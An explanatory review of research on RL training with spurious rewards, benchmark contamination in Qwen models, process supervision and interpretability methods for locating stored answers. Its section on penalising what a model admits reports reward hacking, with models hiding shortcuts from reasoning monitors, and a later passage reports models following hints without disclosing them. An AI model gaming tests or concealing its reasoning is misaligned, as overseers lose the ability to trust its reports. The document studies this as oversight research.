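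Showing more of the question makes the test less reliable. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 questions exactly and Llama completed 10%, although neither could have seen them. The last few words of an AIME question are often a stock phrase, such as "Find m + n."

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given 60% of the text, and 41.2% when given 40%. Llama correctly answered 2.4% when given 60%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2% and Llama scored 1%.

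The model could have reached these correct answers without remembering them. Once it has restored the missing words, it has the whole question and can solve it by a general method. In the 2^24 problem, n must divide 24, which has eight divisors, seven of them greater than 1, so a model can work out the answer 7 without having memorized it. The researchers suspect that Qwen had also seen worked solutions, since its continuations contained coherent derivations and even valid Python code, which it had no way to run. That is plausible for questions so widely published, but a capable model could also have written such solutions itself.

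### Training on freshly generated arithmetic

The researchers then needed problems that Qwen could not have memorised. They wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions at random from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of these numbers. An expression takes between 1 and 20 steps to evaluate, and there are 1,000 expressions for each length. A five-step example is

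45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² ≈ 8586.000365.

The ordinary reward of 1 or 0 doesn't suit such answers, because a model almost never gets every decimal right and so would rarely earn anything. The researchers replaced it with a graded reward. For a model's answer a and the true value b,

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first deduction depends on the absolute error and the second on the relative error. For the expression above, an answer of 8586 earns almost full marks, while 8587 earns about 0.5.

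Training used 700 expressions of a given length, and another 300 were kept for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on both five-step and ten-step expressions. It eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so training had done more than make the original model's best answers more frequent. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers made training unstable. They brought small gains at most on five-step expressions, and these faded on ten-step ones. Performance collapsed under inverted rewards.

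Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards, and even then it did not beat the best of its 16 original attempts. Random rewards did not help Qwen on new arithmetic, even though it seems to be the stronger model at mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

The comparison is weaker support for this conclusion than it appears, because MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than whether Qwen had seen them. MATH-500 contains varied word problems with short answers, while RandomCalculation contains long numerical expressions with decimal answers, and the two used different reward formulas. Random rewards might fail on RandomCalculation because evaluating an expression depends on accurate arithmetic, whereas choosing a better approach can help more on a word problem. Unpublished competition problems in the style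 of MATH-500 would have made a closer comparison.

### Format, code and a biased algorithm

Several other changes could raise Qwen's score without better reasoning or recall. The simplest is adapting to the prompt format. Chat models receive questions inside a template, fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Qwen's base models had not been trained on the template, and using it sharply lowered their MATH-500 scores. An experiment that starts from this lowered score will show a large gain once the model learns to handle the template.

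*Reasoning or Memorization?* found that much of the apparent improvement was of this kind. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached roughly the accuracy it had already shown without the template. The paper interprets this as a sign of recall, but a format effect would explain it equally well. The training restored an ability the model already had, whatever that ability was based on.

Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on how Qwen reasons. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a Python program as part of its working and predicts the output without running it. Its responses with code are more accurate than those without, and during training their share rose from about two-thirds to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. Llama has no comparable habit that the training could strengthen.

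The RandomCalculation results do not rule this out. Writing a program helps organise a word problem, but copying an arithmetic expression into Python helps little if nobody runs the program. Training could therefore have increased the use of code on both kinds of problem but raised accuracy only on MATH-500.

All of these accounts need a reason why random rewards have any consistent effect. A response is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one, so over many responses the changes should cancel. They fail to cancel because GRPO includes clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can move the model. The rule depends on the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one:

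- If the ratio rises above 1 + c, positive advantages no longer raise the probability, but negative advantages still lower it.
- If the ratio falls below 1 − c, negative advantages no longer lower the probability, but positive advantages still raise it.

On average, then, random rewards push a probability back towards its old value when it has moved too far away. With c = 0.2, a probability that started at 0.5 is pushed back up if it falls below 0.4 and back down if it rises above 0.6, and the two effects balance. For a token that started at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the upward push ever applies. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

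Clipping explains why the model changes, but not why the change makes it more accurate. Accuracy improves only if the model's likely tokens already lead to correct answers. That might be because the model has stored the answers, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes, or because its usual style of reasoning works well. In the paper's comparison of responses before and after training, the overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 for MATH-500 under random rewards and about 0.25 for RandomCalculation. This doesn't settle the question, because either recall or a familiar way of handling familiar kinds of problem would keep the wording stable.

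*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies clipping under random rewards, and finds that the updates mainly change the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens. Its researchers believe that their training problems were uncontaminated, because none of the datasets is listed as a source for Qwen2.5-Math. The training is therefore less likely to have merely rehearsed stored problems. A contaminated test could still affect the result, because a model trained on new problems can still recall answers to old ones.

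*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the network layers that carry the recalled answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better formatting could produce the same pattern, so this selection may include questions whose answers the model never stored.

Contamination is well established for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500. It is unclear how much of the improvement under spurious rewards came from recall, and formatting probably accounts for a good part of it. Either way, a higher benchmark score after answer-checked training is not enough to show that a model has learned to reason better.

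### Checking the steps

A natural remedy is to reward sound working as well as the right answer, which researchers call process supervision. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tried it on chess, where a program can check many claims about a position. They first fine-tuned two open models on 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed layout. Each analysis considered three candidate moves and stated, among other things, what each one captured, how play might continue and the resulting chance of winning. The researchers then continued with reinforcement learning, using a reward of the form

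R = reward for format + reward for the final move + λ × (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K).

Each r_k scores one kind of claim in the analysis against the rules of chess or the calculations of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The weights w_k add up to 1 and shift during training towards the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong most often. Without this shift, the model can get most of the reward from easy claims, such as which piece a move captures, and neglect the difficult estimates of who is winning.

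For comparison, the researchers ran the same training without the last term, so the reward depended only on the format and the final move. The reward for the move was graded, using an estimate of the chance of winning after it. They ran a similar experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with an extra reward for correct arithmetic in each step and for agreement between the working and the final answer.

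In the table, consistency for chess is the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest in its analysis. For GSM8K, it is the share of responses whose final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning.

| Task and model | Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Outcome reward | 53.4% | 72.1% |
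| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome reward | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Chess, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome and step rewards | 54.5% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 82.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Outcome reward | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Outcome and step rewards | 76.3% | 88.9% |

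Training on outcomes alone more than doubled accuracy in chess, but moves followed from the analysis less often. The Llama-based model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. On GSM8K, 76.0% of answers were right and 37.9% of responses were inconsistent. These figures add up to 113.9%, so at least 13.9% of responses had a correct answer that disagreed with their reasoning, much as in the divisor transcript.

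Recall is unlikely to explain most of the chess results, because the test used positions held out from training. The models had probably learned to judge a position without writing the judgement down. A contradiction between the working and the answer is therefore evidence that the answer did not come from the working, but not that it came from memory.

Step rewards restored consistency without lowering accuracy. On GSM8K, they also raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 65.8% with outcome rewards alone to 90.5%. But the method works only when a program can find each claim in the layout and a reliable source can check it. Chess and simple arithmetic meet both conditions, but competition proofs seldom do.

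### Learned judges of reasoning

For less structured problems, developers can train a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. If they use its scores directly as rewards, the language model can learn to exploit the scorer's errors. The scorer learned from a fixed set of solutions, while the language model keeps changing and eventually writes solutions unlike any in that set. If the scorer overrates some of these, training reinforces them.

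Ye and colleagues try to limit this problem with a method called PROF, which uses the step scores only to choose which responses the model trains on:

1. The software samples more responses than it needs and runs the answer checker on each.
2. The process reward model scores every step, and the software averages the scores. A penalty applies to responses that have only one step or too many.
3. The software separates correct responses from incorrect ones and decides how many of each to keep, aiming for equal numbers.
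4. Among the correct responses, it keeps those with the highest step scores. Among the incorrect ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores.
5. Training continues on the responses that remain, with rewards based on the final answer as before.

The fourth step removes correct answers with poor reasoning, and in one version also removes wrong answers whose reasoning was mostly good. With the same amount of computation, PROF improved accuracy by almost 2 percentage points more than the methods it was compared with.

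Its filter is weaker than it first appears. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct responses in the Qwen sample removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, but discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. By these figures, the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning fell only from 26% to about 18%, and the filter also discarded about 44% of those with sound reasoning.

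Evaluation can apply the same principle by counting an answer only if its reasoning is sound. If a model answers 60% of problems correctly and 26% of those answers rest on flawed reasoning, its score drops to about 44%. Mang and colleagues, who described Miracle Steps, used such a measure for the 2024 AIME. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 responses reached the right answer by sound reasoning. Compared with training on final answers alone, training with a reward that graded the whole solution against a rubric for each problem raised the share of problems solved from 26.7% to 62.6%. It also reduced Miracle Steps by 71%.

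None of these methods can distinguish a recalled solution from an original one, since both can be valid at every step. They also cannot detect a recalled answer if the model writes a valid derivation that leads to it. Process supervision may even make recall harder to notice, because it trains models to avoid the gaps and arithmetic errors that currently reveal it.

### Penalties on what a model admits

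Rewarding correct steps is different from punishing a model for what it reveals in its reasoning. The difference matters for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. Models often discuss these shortcuts in their reasoning before taking them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, warned that heavily penalizing a model for these admissions can teach it to hide its shortcuts.

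Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures all describe the same set of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

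OpenAI accidentally let graders see the written reasoning in some training runs for its recent models, but this seems to have done less damage. OpenAI found no sign that it had made the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour, and Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The effect probably depends on how strongly the reward responds to what the model writes. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

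Some current models now rarely take shortcuts. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a 25-scenario test by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. Several models from other developers did so more than 10% of the time. However, the test measures cheating on tasks, and a model that never cheats in this way may still recall answers.

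It may be possible to teach models to disclose where an answer came from. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, and rewarded them for choosing that answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses followed the hint without saying so. When the model was first fine-tuned to acknowledge hints, the figure was 6%, and the model mentioned the hint's influence 94% of the time.

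A recalled answer resembles such a hint because it gives the model a result to aim for before it has reasoned. But the researchers had put the hints in the questions, so they could tell whether an admission was accurate. Nothing in a question shows whether the model recalled the answer, so training a model to admit to recall would first require another way to detect it.

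## How a stored answer is retrieved inside the network

Researchers can seldom tell from a response alone whether the model recalled its answer. With an open model, they can also record the network's internal values, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

### The residual stream and feed-forward memories

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each layer adds two updates:

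hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l. The attention module produces aₗ, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block produces mₗ by processing each token's vector separately. The running total, hₗ, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Most of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward blocks. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that each block works like a memory with thousands of entries. Each entry has a key, which responds to a pattern in the text so far, and a value, a vector that the block adds to the residual stream when the key responds. Annotators examined the passages that most strongly activated each of 160 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles,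 and found a recognisable pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers often responded to a particular last word, while those in the upper layers often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

Newer models, including Qwen2.5, use a gated version of the block. For an input x,

k = SiLU(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)

output = k W_down = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + …

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Each kᵢ sets how much of the stored vector wᵢ the block adds. If a unit's "up" value is 2 and its gate value is 4, then kᵢ is 7.86. With a gate value of −4, kᵢ is only −0.14, so the unit contributes very little.

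A stored answer may be spread across several units. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 units. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's highest-ranked token was not the top token of any single unit. Finding information in the units is also weaker evidence of memory than it seems. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise properties such as sentiment from feed-forward activity in Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers were about 83% accurate, but they reached about 80% on an untrained network with random weights. Researchers therefore need to intervene in the network as well as read from it.

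### Answers that become easier to predict

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* applies both approaches to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It compares the base model with a version that Shao and colleagues trained on spurious rewards, to find out whether the training had brought out answers the model had already stored.

They began with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens,

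perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(token)),

where P is the probability the model gives each correct token. A one-token answer with probability 0.25 has perplexity 4. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the perplexity falls to 2.

As Qwen trained on rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text of problem and answer rose. For Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, perplexity rose on both. Qwen's perplexity stayed high on the answers to LiveMathBench, which was too recent for it to have memorised.

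Since the reward favoured wrong answers, the training must have strengthened something the model already had. That could be stored answers, but it could also be an ability to calculate quickly without writing out steps, which works better on the easier MATH-500 questions than on LiveMathBench. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that spurious rewards also make a model's output more deterministic. This alone would lower the perplexity of the right answer on questions where the model already leaned towards it.

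### Copying activity from one model to the other

Activation patching tests which parts of a network cause a change in behaviour. Researchers run two models on the same question, copy one component's activity from the first model into the second, and check whether the second now gives the first model's answer. If it does, the copied activity carried enough information to change the result.

The researchers copied activity from the trained Qwen model into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying the outputs of feed-forward blocks restored more correct answers than copying the outputs of attention modules, which fits the idea that feed-forward blocks hold the stored material. The effect was strong from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, the effect was weak throughout.

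The researchers concluded that layers 18 to 20 (the "anchor") trigger the retrieval of stored answers and that layers from 21 onwards (the "adapters") adapt to the signal. But patching earlier layers worked about as well, so the patching results don't single out layers 18 to 20, which are just the last three before the effect drops.

A second test supports a change at about this depth. The researchers replaced the matrices in each feed-forward block, one at a time, with uninformative ones and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For W_up and W_gate, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22 in Qwen but kept rising with depth in Llama. The researchers interpreted the peak as where training had changed the weights most. However, the test measures how much the output depends on a matrix, which can differ from how much training altered it.

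### Reading the answer layer by layer

The logit lens shows which token the model would favour if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies the network's final step early:

probabilities after layer l = softmax(LN(hₗ) W_U)

Layer normalization (LN) rescales the vector, the unembedding matrix W_U maps it to a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Applying the same steps to the output of a single feed-forward block shows which tokens that block promotes.

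The main example in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* is a MATH-500 question that asks for a + b, where a < x < b is the solution to −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8. Dividing by 2 and adding 1 gives −1 < x < 5, so the answer is 4. The researchers sampled one response that ended with the answer 4 and another that ended with 3.

In the correct response, the feed-forward block at layer 19 produced an early signal. The signal weakened at layers 21 and 22, and then the block at layer 23 strongly promoted "4". In the wrong response, the blocks at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model wrote 3. The researchers concluded that the later blocks store the answer and the middle layers determine whether the model retrieves it.

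The two written solutions suggest a simpler explanation. The correct one is a valid derivation that ends in −1 + 5 = 4, so the model could have taken the answer from its own working. The wrong one contains a Python program that adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper bound, which gives −1 + 4 = 3, the answer the model wrote. The lens shows which token a layer promotes but not why, so the "4" inside the network could be a stored answer, the result of an unwritten calculation from an easy question, or the upper bound of 4 in the program.

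In Llama and OLMo, the answer token became likely only in the last few layers, whether the answer was right or wrong. Qwen behaved differently, but memorisation may not be the reason, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Restoring the original weights

The researchers then replaced some of the model's feed-forward weights. They compared the suspected leaks from the previous section, which the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, with "stable" questions, which it got right both times. The table shows accuracy on the suspected leaks, in per cent, after these replacements.

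| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78 | 50 |
| Trained model | 98 | 88 |
| Trained model, layers 18–20 restored to base weights | 86 | 72 |
| Trained model, layers 21–22 restored to base weights | 92 | 78 |
| Base model with only layers 21–22 from the trained model | 80 | 32 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 did more damage than restoring layers 21 and 22. Filling layers 18 to 20 with random weights cut accuracy on the suspected MATH-500 questions to 34%. This shows the layers are needed, but randomising any three layers would probably harm a network, and the researchers give no comparison with other layers.

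The 78% in the first row is odd, because these are supposed to be questions the base model got wrong. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes the figure to contamination from before the reinforcement learning. Contamination could explain how the base model knew the answers, but not why it had failed the same questions earlier.

Chance is one likely reason. A model samples its tokens, so it sometimes fails a question that it usually solves. Suppose a model solves each of 400 questions 80% of the time. It will fail about 80 of them on a first attempt, and if those 80 are tested again, it will solve about 64 of them, which is still 80%. Differences in the prompt or in how the software extracted the answers could have the same effect.

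If so, training raised accuracy on these questions from 78% to 98%. Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained. The training may have helped the model retrieve stored answers or made it more consistent at solving problems it could already solve.

The stable questions are a weak control for the same reason. The base model had already solved them, so restoring its weights was unlikely to lower accuracy much. Accuracy hardly changed, which the researchers took as a sign that ordinary reasoning doesn't depend on these layers.

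Mixing weights from two models can also lower accuracy by itself. The base model scored 50% on the suspected Minerva questions. Its score fell to 46% when layers 18 to 22 came from the trained model, and fell further when only layers 21 and 22 did. Some of the loss after restoring layers 18 to 20 could therefore come from a mismatch between layers.

The researchers count Minerva Math as contaminated, but *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of its questions from their opening words. If Qwen had not memorised Minerva, the drop from 88% to 72% would show that restoring these layers can undo gains that don't come from recall.

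The best evidence that the effect is specific to contaminated questions comes from LiveMathBench, where accuracy on the wrong-to-right questions stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers restored. But this group is probably small, because the trained model solved only 21 of the benchmark's 100 questions in another test in the paper. The researchers think the gains on LiveMathBench came from better formatting, because the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. Better formatting could also have moved some MATH-500 questions from wrong to right.

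### Turning individual units up and down

A more precise intervention changes only a few units. For each layer, the researchers chose ten feed-forward units that were strongly active and whose stored vectors promoted tokens of the correct answer. They multiplied each unit's kᵢ by a factor α, which suppresses the unit when below 1 and amplifies it when above 1.

The effect was largest at layer 18, but it was small even there. Suppression lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points and amplification raised it by 4.4, while LiveMathBench showed no consistent pattern. In a wider test of all 28 layers, accuracy ranged from 32.5% to 57.5% in steps of 2.5 points, which is consistent with a sample of 40 questions. In a sample of that size, a change of 4 points is only one or two answers.

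One response under strong amplification looks much like recall. The problem is to add up

F₂/(F₁F₃) + F₃/(F₂F₄) + F₄/(F₃F₅) + …,

where F₁ = F₂ = 1 and each later Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. Since Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ₊₂ − Fₙ, each term equals 1/Fₙ − 1/Fₙ₊₂. Almost everything cancels, leaving 1/F₁ + 1/F₂ = 2.

The model didn't find this cancellation. It wrote a program and made up the program's output, a list of partial sums that began 0.5, 1.167, 1.567 and rose to 2.519. The third should have been 1.467, and the true sums never exceed 2. The model then wrote that the sums were approaching 2 and gave 2 as its answer.

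As in the divisor transcript, the answer is right and the working contradicts it. But the researchers chose the units to amplify partly because those units promoted the token "2", so amplifying them would push the model towards 2 whether they held a stored answer, took part in a calculation or just represented the number. A fairer test would choose the units without using the answer.

A later version of the intervention acts only on questions that a linear probe flags as suspicious. The probe, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at layer 19, scores each question. If a question scores higher than 99% of a set of control questions, the intervention halves the activity of the 50 units that the probe ranks highest.

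| Questions | Probe triggered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, wrong before training and right after | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.16% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH (easy, English) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The intervention removed the correct answers to 19 of the 79 questions in the suspected group that triggered it. The model still answered the other 60 correctly, either because it had another way to retrieve the answers or because it had solved the problems.

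The probe was not triggered by questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the intervention never ran on them, and the unchanged scores don't show that it leaves genuine reasoning intact. The probe may have learned to detect memorised questions, or it may have learned what MATH-500 questions look like, since they are easier than those in the newer benchmarks and differ in style. It would help to know how often the probe is triggered by MATH-500 questions that the model had answered correctly all along, but the published comparison leaves these out.

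All the positive evidence comes from Qwen models, and it is mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 suspected questions from 39.5% to 2.6%, or from 15 correct answers to one. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern under the logit lens, but its patching results looked like those of Llama and OLMo. The study provides reasonable evidence that spurious training changed something important in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math, but it does not establish that the models retrieve stored answers there.

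### A direction between reasoning and memory

Another approach looks for a general difference between reasoning and remembering. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave models two sets of questions. One required reasoning, such as school mathematics, and the other required factual knowledge. For a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o decided which group each belonged to. At each layer, the researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the question and calculated

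r = average over reasoning questions − average over memory questions.

This gives a direction r in the residual stream. Adding a multiple of r to the stream makes the model's internal state more like its usual state on reasoning questions, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

The researchers tested this on four base models with 7 to 9 billion weights and tuned the strength of the change on separate questions. Adding r raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%, and Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the exam questions that required reasoning from 29.2% to 44.7%. The gains on the other reasoning tests ranged from zero, for Mistral-7B on a multilingual version of GSM8K, to 9.3 points, for Llama3-8B on the exam questions. Subtracting r generally helped with factual questions.

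The result most relevant to contamination comes from comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. Subtracting r reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K, where a slight subtraction even raised accuracy a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the original problems and could still answer them with their reasoning suppressed. This is more plausible because the two benchmarks require similar arithmetic, though changing the numbers can also make a problem harder.

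The labels describe what a question appears to need, not how the model answered it, so the direction does not detect recall. A memorised competition problem would still be labelled a reasoning question, and the contrast between reasoning questions and trivia might reflect differences in subject or wording instead.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this concern on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier based only on which words each question contained reached 96%, so the direction might largely reflect vocabulary. Hong and colleagues had found that their direction worked across English and Chinese. Shared words cannot explain that result, but the two groups of questions still differed in subject matter.

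Nabi also compared the base model with a GRPO-trained version. The two groups remained easy to separate, but the direction had changed. Its cosine similarity to the original averaged 0.45 across layers (1 would mean no change). A direction measured before reinforcement learning may therefore not describe the model well after training.

### Removing memorised text from the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) separated memory from other abilities without labelling questions. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a particular direction.

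Reciting a memorised passage depends on precise weights, so the loss for that passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space. These directions differ between passages, so each looks nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. A direction with curvature 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.01, while a direction with curvature 1 for every text has an average of 1. Removing the directions that are flat on average should therefore remove memorised passages and leave widely used abilities in place.

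To do this for a weight matrix W, the researchers split it into components of size uᵢᵀ W vⱼ, where each vⱼ is a pattern in the matrix's inputs and each uᵢ is a pattern in the gradients at its output. The average curvature of a component is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures the strength of the input pattern and λᵢ the strength of the gradient pattern. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited layers 23 to 25 of the 32 in OLMo-2-7B, which they chose by testing where edits best suppressed memorised text.

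| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA, with a relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
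| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Editing the model hurt its factual recall, but it hurt arithmetic more. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added them up to 220, where the original had written 260.

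Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised pieces of arithmetic, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it may calculate with precise weights that few other tasks use. Both would appear flat on average, so the method cannot distinguish them. The method also targets word-for-word recitation, but a model could store a competition answer such as 237 without being able to recite the problem.

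The damage to arithmetic makes the other studies harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues classify GSM8K as a reasoning task, while Merullo and colleagues find that it depends heavily on the same kind of weights as memorised text. Both results can hold if a model solves a word problem by using reasoning to choose the steps and narrow, memory-like mechanisms to carry them out. In that case, a drop in mathematics scores after someone suppresses "memory" inside a model is not enough to show that the model had recalled its answers, because the intervention may have damaged its arithmetic.

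## How a derivation is written toward an answer already fixed

If a model retrieves an answer while still processing the problem, that answer can influence every step it writes. A **pre-committed answer** is one that researchers can read from the network's internal state before the model writes any reasoning. A **post-hoc derivation** is reasoning that the model writes to reach an answer that is already fixed.

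Ordinary next-token prediction is enough to produce one. The probability of the next step is a sum over possible final answers:

P(step | question) = sum over answers of P(answer | question) × P(step | question, answer)

A model that is unsure of the answer spreads its predictions over steps that lead to different results. If it already gives 237 a probability of 99%, the sum over possible answers shrinks to nearly one term, and the likeliest steps are those found in solutions that end in 237. Suppose two opening steps are equally likely at first, but one leads to 237 in 90% of solutions and the other in 10%. Given that the answer is 237, the first step has a probability of 90%. A network need not calculate this sum explicitly. The worked solutions in its training data mostly end in the right result, so the result helps predict the steps.

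Much of the line before a final answer can also be worked out from the answer itself. In the divisor problem, there are 2^15 subsets, so the denominator has to be a power of two. The only such proper fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 237 is 109/128. A model that had stored only 237 could therefore work back to 109/128, and from there to the count of 27,904 subsets.

Both the written working and the model's internal answer affect the final number it predicts. If they disagree and the internal answer has more influence, the last line won't follow from the rest of the derivation.

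### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for post-hoc reasoning without looking inside the network. They had a 175-billion-parameter dialogue model write 100 samples of reasoning, usually three to six sentences long, for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They then cut each sample off after every sentence, and also before the first, and asked the model for its answer each time. If that answer matched the one given after the complete reasoning, the missing sentences had made no difference.

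On three sets of school-level science questions, reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Reasoning also improved accuracy more on AQuA, raising it from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without it. Getting the same answer without reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning played no part in producing the answer when it was present, since a model may be able to reach an easy answer either way.

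The researchers also inserted mistakes into the working. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the working, the model continued to 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer. The altered working had clearly affected the choice.

But the model had already given its choice at the end of the altered reasoning, before the researchers asked for a final answer, and it may have just repeated that choice. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of such tests. When a model is given finished reasoning, it tends to rely on the stated answer instead of retracing the steps.

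Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. This is consistent with larger models having more answers available before they reason, whether from memory or quick calculation. Lanham and colleagues could not distinguish between the two because they had no independent view of the models' internal process.

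Earlier in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues had put worked examples in the prompt that favoured a particular answer, as they would if the correct option were always (A). According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers followed the bias, but it justified them on other grounds and never mentioned the examples in its reasoning.

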